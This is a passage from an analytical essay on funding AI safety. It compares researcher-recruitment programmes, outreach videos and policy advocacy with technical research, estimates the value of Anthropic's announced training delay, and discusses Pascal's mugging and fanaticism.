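For most of CFAR's history, this gap mattered less to its funders than one might expect. Anna Salamon writes that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or would otherwise help with AI risk. As recruitment, the workshops can be judged by how many people they brought into useful work. A hundred places at the top price of $4,900 cost $490,000. If one of those hundred guests began a ten-year research career worth $1 million because of the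 workshop, the multiplier would be about two before any discount for delay. Nobody has measured the actual conversion rate.

Salamon now thinks that recruitment damaged the training. She was frightened about AI and paid most attention to guests who might work on it, donate or spread the group's culture, so the alumni community became narrower. This seriously weakens the argument that CFAR improves judgement about unknown risks, because a group facing such risks has the greatest need for people who think differently from its founders.

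CFAR has tried to correct this in its new workshops, which are roughly two-thirds classic material and one-third new. CFAR says the first of these, in November 2025, was its first mainline workshop since 2022. The 2015 results therefore come from an older version of the programme.

### Modelling the supply of researchers

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built a detailed model of field-building in 2023. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, defined as a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). The Center weights other work against this standard, counting a professor as ten scientists, for example, and a doctoral student as a tenth of one.

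*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years on a relevant topic, instead of an irrelevant one. The expected gain is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years

or 58 per million dollars. The full model adds estimates of each person's ability, career path, choice of topic and chance of leaving AI research. It also treats research as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, partly because early researchers can shape a field while it is small.

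Dividing each result by the return on simply paying a researcher gives the implied multiplier, which already includes the discount for delay.

| Programme | Research years per $1 million | Compared with paying a scientist | Compared with paying a doctoral student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | 4.7 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
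| Student group at a top university | 140 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 | 2 | 10 |

A donor should narrowly prefer hiring an excellent scientist to funding the student group, but should prefer the group by a factor of four if the only alternative is funding another doctoral student. The right-hand columns differ so much because the Center assumed that a scientist's labour is worth ten times a doctoral student's, and that the student is also less productive.

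Delay reduces the estimated benefit in this model too. Accounting for time, changing productivity and people leaving the field cut the Center's estimate for the undergraduate stipends from 18,000 research years per million dollars to 340. The estimate for the student group fell less because some of its members were already doctoral students who would soon be doing research.

To account for people who would have entered the field anyway, the model estimates each participant's research with and without the programme and counts only the difference. This is the right calculation, but most of the inputs are guesses made after "a short moment of thought". Switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change the final estimate of the benefit by a factor of a thousand. One reader asked which numbers came from evidence collected by the programmes and which were the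 Center's own views.

The Center's figures for professional events show how sensitive such models are to their assumptions. It estimated that a conference social costing $5,200 produced 29,000 years of research per million dollars, about 170 times the return on paying a scientist. That result relies on the assumption that attendees' later research would shift very slightly towards safety, by an amount too small for anyone to distinguish from zero.

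### Would they have become researchers anyway?

Training programmes usually estimate their effect by surveying alumni. In MATS's October 2024 alumni analysis, 10% said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In answer to a separate question, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers.

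Participants' accounts of what they might have done instead of the winter 2023–24 programme give a more mixed picture. 24% told MATS that they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% that they might have done it with one, and 21% that they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. They could choose several answers, but the programme evidently brought some people into the field and helped others who were already on their way into it.

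A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help its owner win a job that another good researcher would have taken.

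*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* explains why both possibilities matter. A programme adds a researcher only if the person would not otherwise have become one and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Suppose the first condition holds for half of MATS fellows, and the second for 30% of those. The programme then adds 0.15 researchers per fellow, at a cost of $272,000 per added researcher. A ten-year career would still give a multiplier of 3.7, though this is far below the 24 in the first calculation.

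An evaluation specialist from outside AI safety checked 17 programmes that train or place people in the field. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, although at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. In the MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests many were determined to enter the field anyway.

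Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to speed talented people into safety careers, and that not every placement has to be one that wouldn't have happened without it. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a fellow starts useful research six months earlier, the gain is about $50,000 of work for $40,800, and it comes soon enough to avoid most of the discount. This holds only if the early start adds to the total amount of research.

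Programmes could learn more by comparing the applicants they barely accepted with those they barely rejected. The two groups should be similar, because selectors are poor at ranking people near the line. In one retrospective assessment of 60 junior researchers, the two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. Roughly 600 reached the final stage and 120 received offers. Evaluators should be able to find out from public sources what many of the rest did next, with suitable safeguards for their privacy.

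Kidd objected to choosing fellows by lottery because time is short and MATS would sometimes turn away a better candidate. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to comparing past applicants, which would not change who gets in. Kidd also said Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail but has not published the results, so major funders may know more than outside donors.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme where small teams do research projects, has the most openly published outside assessment. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which estimates that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Arb looked up the careers of 101 participants and judged whether those who had moved into research would have succeeded without the camp. This is better than relying on participants' own opinions, but it is still a judgement,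 and Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field.

AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If that is right, the camp adds researchers far more cheaply than MATS would under the invented rates above. But the two programs' researchers may differ greatly in ability, and nobody has compared them on the same scale.

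### Reaching people through video

Online video can reach potential recruits long before they apply to a programme. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by their "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. They multiplied the minutes people watched by three weights: how important the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched what the donor wanted to promote.

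They found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar could instead buy about 8 minutes of advertising on YouTube, or 10 minutes of a person's time at the average global income. The minutes in these comparisons are unweighted, so part of the channels' advantage comes from the weights. The figures are averages over past spending, while a new donor needs to know what the next video would achieve.

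The creators soon disputed the data. Michaël Trazzi said that Abramovitch and Austin had underestimated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and overestimated their cost. His corrections raised the result from 18 to 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included unpaid time. Counting that time is reasonable, since a creator cannot work unpaid for ever. Robert Miles, one of the best-known AI safety video makers, thought the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, because it overestimated his funding and left out videos made for another channel.

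Even correct data wouldn't settle the harder question of how much a minute of viewing is worth. Jeff Kaufman preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour, although the second gives more minutes. Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok videos came first. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had last taken action because of a video of a minute or less. Both sides have a point, because a short video may introduce an idea to many people, while a long one may change a few careers.

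Another commenter, Lucia, noted that the metric measures how much people watch, not what they do afterwards. It doesn't discount viewers who would have found the subject anyway, and it may even give channels a higher score for attracting them. Miles's audience received a high weight partly because people already working in AI safety named him so often.

Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If each does ten years of research, the videos will have produced $3 million of work for an estimated $1 million, including Miles's unpaid time. That is a multiplier of three from these people alone, and there may well be more such viewers. But the three might have entered the field anyway. Asking new researchers how they first heard of AI safety, and then what else they had seen, would be more informative than further refining the value of a minute of viewing.

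### Who gets the credit?

A researcher might watch Miles's videos, join a student group and then attend MATS. If every step was necessary, each programme can truthfully claim one researcher, and a donor who adds up the claims will count three. If any one step would have been enough, removing a single programme would not lose the researcher, so the same reasoning gives each programme no credit, even though removing all three would.

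Donors can avoid this mistake by asking what their own grant changes, given what others will fund anyway. This works for a single grant, but someone deciding how much to spend on all the programmes that bring people into the field should estimate how many researchers there would be with all of them and with none. The Center for AI Safety does not do this in its model, and it warns that interactions between programmes could be crucial.

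### Recruits who make AI more dangerous

Some people who enter the field to make AI safer later help to make it more capable. Among respondents to MATS's 2024 survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research, while only 1.4% said they were working on capabilities. Suppose that each added capabilities researcher cancels out the work of h safety researchers. Recruitment then does net good if the share who go into capabilities is below

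1 ÷ (1 + h)

At 1.4%, h would have to exceed 70 for the harm to outweigh the benefit. Supporters of recruitment argue that h is probably below one, because far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one more person in capabilities makes less difference than one more in safety.

Some of the harm may not show up in job titles. In the later survey, between half and all of the respondents in each cohort reported a connection to a leading AI company, and the published breakdown doesn't separate those companies' safety teams from the rest. Safety work can also make a product easier to sell. Kidd acknowledges serious disagreement about whether training on human feedback, the method Christiano helped pioneer, was good for safety overall. If such work counts as harmful, the true share could be many times 1.4%.

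### Scandal and dilution

A growing community can also harm the work of its existing members. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist who had set out to earn money to give away. Some organisations never received grants that FTX had promised, and others feared having to return money they had already spent.

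MacAskill thinks the movement then made things worse by worrying too much about its image, which emptied its online discussions and strengthened the impression that it was dying. He argues that effective altruism will be controversial whatever it does, so its members should concentrate on finding and defending the truth. This is sensible advice about communication, but it doesn't show that a larger movement would be less likely to produce another Bankman-Fried, and one such recruit can do more harm than many good ones do good. If a scandal made AI safety spending 1% less effective for a year, the loss on the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would be $18.5 million, enough to pay for about 450 MATS fellows.

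Rapid growth may also bring in people the field cannot use. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone. The field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, though this is probably an undercount. Żurek finds shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, whom a short fellowship cannot produce. MATS concluded from 23 interviews with employers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out, and that AI automation was raising the standard for human workers.

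Field-builders can answer that juniors will eventually become mentors, and that founders such as Hobbhahn create new jobs. Juniors take years to become mentors, though, and short AI timelines may not allow enough time. The second answer is better, but it makes a stronger case for programmes that look for potential founders and managers than for a general increase in the number of fellows.

### Does effective altruism still help?

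In 2025, Koehler and MacAskill defended building effective altruism at a time when AI safety seemed able to recruit without it. AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses.

Koehler argued that AI will create unfamiliar moral choices, such as whether to give AI systems rights, and that people will need to reason about what is right instead of relying on common sense. She also thought a community with explicit moral aims can help its members resist the temptations of money, status and power. She considered the rationality community flexible but less focused on doing good, and the professional AI safety community less willing to reconsider its aims. She thought a new movement designed for the purpose might be better than any of these communities, but that it would take time and probably fail.

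MacAskill agreed that the movement should survive, but wanted it to spread into subjects that AI safety programmes neglect, including AI welfare, concentration of power and the governance of space. His best argument is that a community has more counterfactual impact in these subjects than in technical safety. A technical safety researcher can now start on about $1 million a year, including shares, at some companies, so people will take those jobs out of ordinary ambition. Few people will work on the moral status of AI systems unless a community encourages them. But these neglected subjects have few organisations to employ new recruits.

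MacAskill also put improving the movement's culture ahead of growth, because recruitment usually takes years and changes in how existing members work can take effect sooner. In the multiplier model, this means accepting a smaller m for a much shorter t. The benefit also increases with the resources available, since a 1% difference is worth more on a larger budget. But he admits that culture is hard to measure, so a donor would find the results even harder to check than those of a fellowship.

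Both sides cited people already in the field as evidence. Caleb Parikh listed more than a dozen influential figures in AI safety with at least some ties to effective altruism, but conceded that he knew many effective altruists and that the movement might no longer be able to attract such people. Another commenter, titotal, replied that the people who really shape advanced AI are those building it at the leading companies, and that Sam Altman, the most influential of them, had publicly broken with effective altruism. Parikh's list is good evidence that the movement attracted important people when few others took AI risk seriously, but much weaker evidence about what another recruit would add now.

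One participant in the private discussion of Koehler's memo doubted that teaching the ideas achieved much by itself. They thought the movement mainly finds people who already think in a similar way and connects them. If so, a donor should fund efforts to find and introduce such people before funding lessons in reasoning.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made the harshest criticism. She called effective altruism's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" and said the movement's growth would teach young people to seek prestigious jobs rather than make flexible decisions. Ben West replied that, in his experience, effective altruists made up more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects, but less than a quarter of the teams at leading AI companies that deal with misuse of their products. Both could be right, because a small share of a large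 company's staff can outnumber almost the whole staff of a small project. A donor who shares Elmore's worry can fund recruitment for particular independent organisations instead of for the movement in general.

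## When do AI strategy, policy and public persuasion beat technical research?

A donor who has settled on AI still has to choose between funding technical research on how to make it safe and funding efforts to influence what companies and governments do with it. Technical research makes a safe design available, but it cannot make anyone use it, and it rarely gives the world more time to find one. Other kinds of work try to get safe designs used and to allow more time to find them. Strategy research looks for rules and agreements that would help, policy work tries to get them adopted, and public persuasion changes what voters, employees and executives will support.

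### Two chances multiplied

If a good outcome requires both a solution and its adoption, then

chance of a good outcome = s × a

where s is the chance that a solution exists in time, and a is the chance that the people building AI adopt it if it does. The formula leaves out the possibility that AI would turn out safe without a solution. Including it would shrink the gains from research and from adoption by the same factor.

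Suppose s is 20% and a is 50%, so the chance of a good outcome, their product, is 10%. Suppose also that $10 million of research would raise s to 20.2%, while the same sum spent on policy would raise a to 50.4%. Policy adds twice as many percentage points to its factor, but research raises the chance of a good outcome more, to 10.10% rather than 10.08%. This is because research increases s by 1% of its starting value, while policy increases a by only 0.8%. The next dollar is best spent on whichever factor it would raise by the larger proportion.

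Policy and research can each affect both factors. If the policy campaign also slows AI development enough to raise s to 20.1%, the total becomes 10.13% and policy beats research. Research can also affect adoption, since companies are more likely to use a safety method that is cheap and doesn't make their products worse.

The deadline model used earlier gives a rough benchmark for policy work. With $3 billion already spent and $10 billion spent by the deadline, another $1 million of research raises s, which is about 21%, by 17 in a million, or 0.008% of its value. If a is 50%, $1 million of policy work would match this if it raised a by 40 in a million. A 1 in 2,500 chance of passing a law that raises adoption from 50% to 60% would be enough. That seems easy to achieve, which is probably the best quick argument for funding policy. But nobody has measured how much $1 million changes the chance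 of such a law, and a badly written law could lower a.

### The case for research, and against more of it

A published safety method remains usable after its grant ends and works whichever party or country is in charge, while the next government can repeal a law and a company can drop a voluntary promise overnight. Other researchers can also rerun an experiment, which nobody can do with a lobbying campaign. Other companies can adopt a technical safety innovation once it is published, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this spread central to his strategy as Anthropic's chief executive.

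These are good reasons for the world to do a lot of technical research, but weaker reasons for a donor to fund more of it, because AI companies need safe products and now employ many safety researchers. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. A grant achieves little if a company would soon have done the same work anyway. Donors can partly avoid this problem by funding research that companies have reason to neglect, such as independent checks on the companies' safety claims.

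Some safety research also makes AI more useful, which speeds up its development. In the deadline model, the cost of this is the safety spending lost when the deadline comes sooner. Suppose the world will be spending $2 billion a year on safety as the deadline approaches, a little more than donors are expected to give in 2026. That is about $5.5 million a day. A $10 million project that brings the deadline forward by two days adds $10 million of research but removes $11 million, so it does slightly more harm than good.

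### Human feedback as the test case

Both sides use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped pioneer, as their example. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly.

When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. In effect, a safety technique had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI then used the technique in ChatGPT.

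In 2023, Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), arguing that it was a simple first step that researchers had to get working before they could make progress on harder alignment problems, and that companies would soon have developed something similar anyway. Critics reply that RLHF turned a text predictor into a product worth paying for, which drew investment into the race to build stronger models. Some add that it aligns models only superficially.

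Companies would plausibly have developed RLHF soon anyway. If Christiano and his colleagues brought it forward by only a few months, they deserve little blame for the investment boom and equally little credit for the safer chatbots. But even a small acceleration can matter. If it made dangerous AI arrive one month earlier, the world would lose the last month of safety research before then, worth about $170 million at the assumed rate of spending. RLHF's contribution to safety would have to exceed that for it to have been worthwhile.

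A donor can try to avoid the dispute by choosing research with little commercial use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power between capabilities and other purposes. Under their strict definition, work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities, so RLHF would too. They admit that it is hard to give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

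### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI, which had stood for technical research in 2013, put policy first, communications second and research third in a January 2024 strategy update. Its communications strategy that May set the goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a shutdown to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

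MIRI's pessimism about alignment research means that s is close to zero in the formula. A rule that makes companies adopt safe designs is worth almost nothing if no safe design will exist, so this pessimism counts against adoption work as much as against research. But it does support policy that buys a great deal of time. Someone who shares MIRI's view should therefore not be satisfied with the laws that many safety advocates have pursued. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) lists transparency rules, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effect on jobs, and concedes that these are not enough.

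MIRI's proposed international agreement, Plan S, has support outside MIRI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, names it as one of two deals the United States might try to negotiate with China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone.

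Muehlhauser had moved MIRI into technical research partly because he expected nobody else to do it. Calls for a slowdown were similarly rare when MIRI changed direction, but they are becoming common. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI deliberately. Another advocate therefore adds less now than in 2024, although existing advocates may find it easier to get people to listen.

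### A donor's model

Michael Dickens moved his giving to AI policy in 2024 and favoured regulation to slow or pause AI development. He had long suspected that alignment research would not be ready in time, but he had been even more pessimistic about policy until regulation turned out to be more popular than he expected.

Dickens compared a donation to a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. If solving alignment costs $10 billion and the world is going to spend almost exactly that, one more donation may be decisive. His median guess was that it would cost $100 billion and the world would spend $1 billion. If he had been fairly sure of both figures, the chance of a donation being decisive would have been extremely small. But he was very unsure of both, so his ranges for them overlapped and research kept some value.

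With the numbers he chose, a dollar spent on policy did about three times as much good as a dollar spent on research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research did more good per dollar if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%, so disagreement about how hard alignment is can be enough to reverse the ranking.

Dickens says he decided to donate to policy work before he built the model, and that if its results had contradicted that decision, he would have tried to change the model before changing his mind. The model is therefore a good account of what he believes, but adds little independent evidence that he is right.

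### How policy and persuasion fail

A technical failure usually leaves a record that others can inspect, but it can be hard to tell whether a political campaign has failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that had won wide support. A year later the state passed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A donor who funded the campaign for SB 1047 might have wasted the money or laid the groundwork for SB 53.

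It is just as hard to trace successes to their causes. After the employees' letter in July, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress in capabilities, and in November Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic. MIRI, the AI Futures Project and the letter's organisers could each claim some of the credit. Amodei himself emphasises how fast AI had advanced since the summer. If that alone would have convinced him, the campaigning made no difference.

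Persuasion can also make things worse. Dickens observed that the companies that did most to accelerate AI all did so in the name of safety. People who hear that AI will be immensely powerful may conclude that they should build it first, and the US government titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI soon, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one. This is an argument for funding strategy research before funding more public warnings about AI.

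The best-known risk of a slowdown is that a less careful country takes the lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues answer that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That lead could shrink if export controls fail, and would matter less if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

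Support for regulation may also become partisan. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. If only one party supports the cause, whatever it gains from such a shift can be lost at the next one. Persuading companies avoids this problem and can work faster, since a chief executive can postpone a training run within weeks, while Congress may take years to act.

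### What is a six-week delay worth?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

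The next day, Lifland wrote that the AI Futures Project's modelling put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. He thought this slightly too low. The project's model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. An estimate of this kind takes three steps:

1. The forecasters represent progress as growth in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As AI improves, it speeds up the research that makes algorithms better.
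2. They choose many sets of plausible values for the uncertain quantities, such as how much better AI gets at research as effective compute grows.
3. For each set, they compare the dates at which AI reaches a milestone with and without the policy. The median is the middle one of the resulting delays.

The delay is so short because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, and staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have. Stopping all progress for 42 days would cause a 42-day delay, so a delay of two and a half days means that about 94% of the usual progress continues.

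Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. A six-week product delay may badly hurt a company even if it barely changes when the world reaches dangerous AI.

Anthropic's other promise may do more. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn, but they are still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

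The table values each delay at $5.5 million a day, the amount the world would spend on safety research in that time. The last column shows how much $1 million of advocacy would have to raise the chance of the measure to match $1 million of research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Research done in that time | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2.5 days | $14 million | 1 in 14 |
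| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | $200 million | 1 in 200 |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | $690 million | 1 in 690 |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | 1 year | $2 billion | 1 in 2,000 |

Larsen and Dean proposed the cap, and the year is their rough estimate. The rows refer to slightly different milestones, and all assume that no rival overtakes the companies that slow down. Still, the table shows what strategy research can contribute. An advocate who compared only the announced lengths would rank six weeks above 14 days and ask for the wrong concession.

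Using the full six weeks in this calculation would value Anthropic's pretraining delay at $230 million, about 17 times too much. A donor should base what they pay on how long dangerous AI is postponed, which can be much shorter than the delay a company announces.

It is unclear how far to trust the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one parameter could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded "huge weaknesses" in the method they had used to set that date, and added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on companies' revenue. Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and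 colleagues, 2026), even the most aggressive version of the forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

An estimated delay is probably more reliable than an estimated date, because a delay is the difference between two dates, and an error that shifts both equally cancels out. Errors about how strongly AI speeds up its own development do not cancel, because the strength of that effect determines how much research slows when a better model arrives late.

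Counting days also leaves out some effects of a delay. Anthropic is using its six weeks to protect a particular set of weights, which could matter a great deal if somebody would otherwise have stolen them. A delay is also worth more when it comes late. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as productive just before the deadline, a week gained then is worth ten weeks gained now, provided companies let the AI work on safety. But one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use the computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, even two and a half days is an overestimate.

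But each year of delay also adds 0.03 percentage points of existential risk from pandemics and nuclear war, on Ord's figures. In the deadline model, an extra year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by about 0.16 points, using the earlier invented chances that a solution is needed (10%) and used (50%). A year's delay would then remove about five times as much risk as it adds. If the chance that the solution is needed were 1%, the delay would increase risk overall.

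Critics of Anthropic think the delays on offer are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during every wait. Amodei had argued in September for "an extra year or two". Only the cap in the table comes close to that, and Larsen and Dean expect even the year it provides to be insufficient unless governments use it to agree on something more durable.

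Policy can also increase the amount of research done before the deadline without moving the deadline much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that makes a company spend more computing power on safety. If the company diverts this power from serving customers and spends more of it early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk scenario. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research improves on this by less than one percentage point. These results assume that computing power reliably turns into safety knowledge, which MIRI doubts. A donor who accepts the assumption should ask policy groups to campaign for larger safety budgets at AI companies. A donor who rejects it should ask them to campaign for delaying the deadline instead.

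## Can comparisons built on small probabilities and guesses be trusted?

A donor deciding between safety research and a policy campaign may have to compare a 17 in a million increase in the chance of finding a solution with a 40 in a million increase in the chance that companies adopt one. Nobody has measured either increase. The chances may be too small to act on, the estimates may be mostly error, and the work may do harm instead of good. Only the first of these problems is "Pascal's mugging", though critics of existential-risk charities often use the name for all three.

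### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the name in a 2007 post, *Pascal’s Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to the puzzle. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) of having such powers and keeping his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life for a wallet that is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected return is

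10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mugger's calculation, so he hands over his wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues for a free pint using plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

Yudkowsky denies that the case for AI safety works like this. When a large effort either succeeds or fails, each dollar accounts for only a tiny share of the chance of success. If $10 billion of work has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, each dollar accounts, on average, for one chance in 100 billion, even though the programme's overall chance is not small. He thinks the case would be a mugging only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working and its supporters used the size of the payoff to stop people asking whether the money could do more elsewhere.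 He said he does not take on long-term projects when their chance of saving the world is as low as 1 in 2,000.

Beckstead made a similar point in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). In some swing states, a voter has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and nobody calls voting a mugging. The same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point is an expected reduction of one in a billion. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that, and at the forum user's price it would cost only $1,000. The one difference he noted is that many other people vote, while few work on existential risk.

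These replies address how small the chance is, but they don't show that the next dollar is well spent. A programme with good odds may already have all the money it can use.

Some defenders of AI safety argue that funding it can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk of catastrophe is high. A recent rejoinder is that donors need to know the chance that their money makes a difference, not the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether humanity survives, and a stranger offers to rig the coin in humanity's favor in exchange for a donor's wallet. The chance of disaster is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly has no power over the coin.

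Karnofsky used "mugging" more narrowly, for a case in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. He told Beckstead that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. Beckstead answered that people can be confident that a probability is above some minimum without knowing exactly what it is. For example, he didn't know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or more. Karnofsky could not name any such minimum for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, so they disagreed about the evidence for that charity rather than about whether small chances matter.

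### Fanaticism

Even a donor who trusts the probabilities must decide how much a tiny chance of an enormous gain is worth. Fanaticism is the view that for any guaranteed good, however great, and any chance of winning, however small, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better than the guaranteed good. Beckstead discussed almost the same idea in his dissertation under the name "recklessness".

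*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous rewards. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

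Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must accept at least one of these conclusions:

- Recklessness: a sure thing, no matter how good, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some finite but much larger gain.
- Timidity: it can be acceptable to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

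Maximising expected value leads to recklessness unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty. Timid theories avoid this, but they can make today's best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe, which Beckstead had already found absurd in his story about the asteroid system. Being unsure which theory is right may not help either, because under a popular way of handling moral uncertainty, anyone who gives recklessness any chance of being correct must act recklessly.

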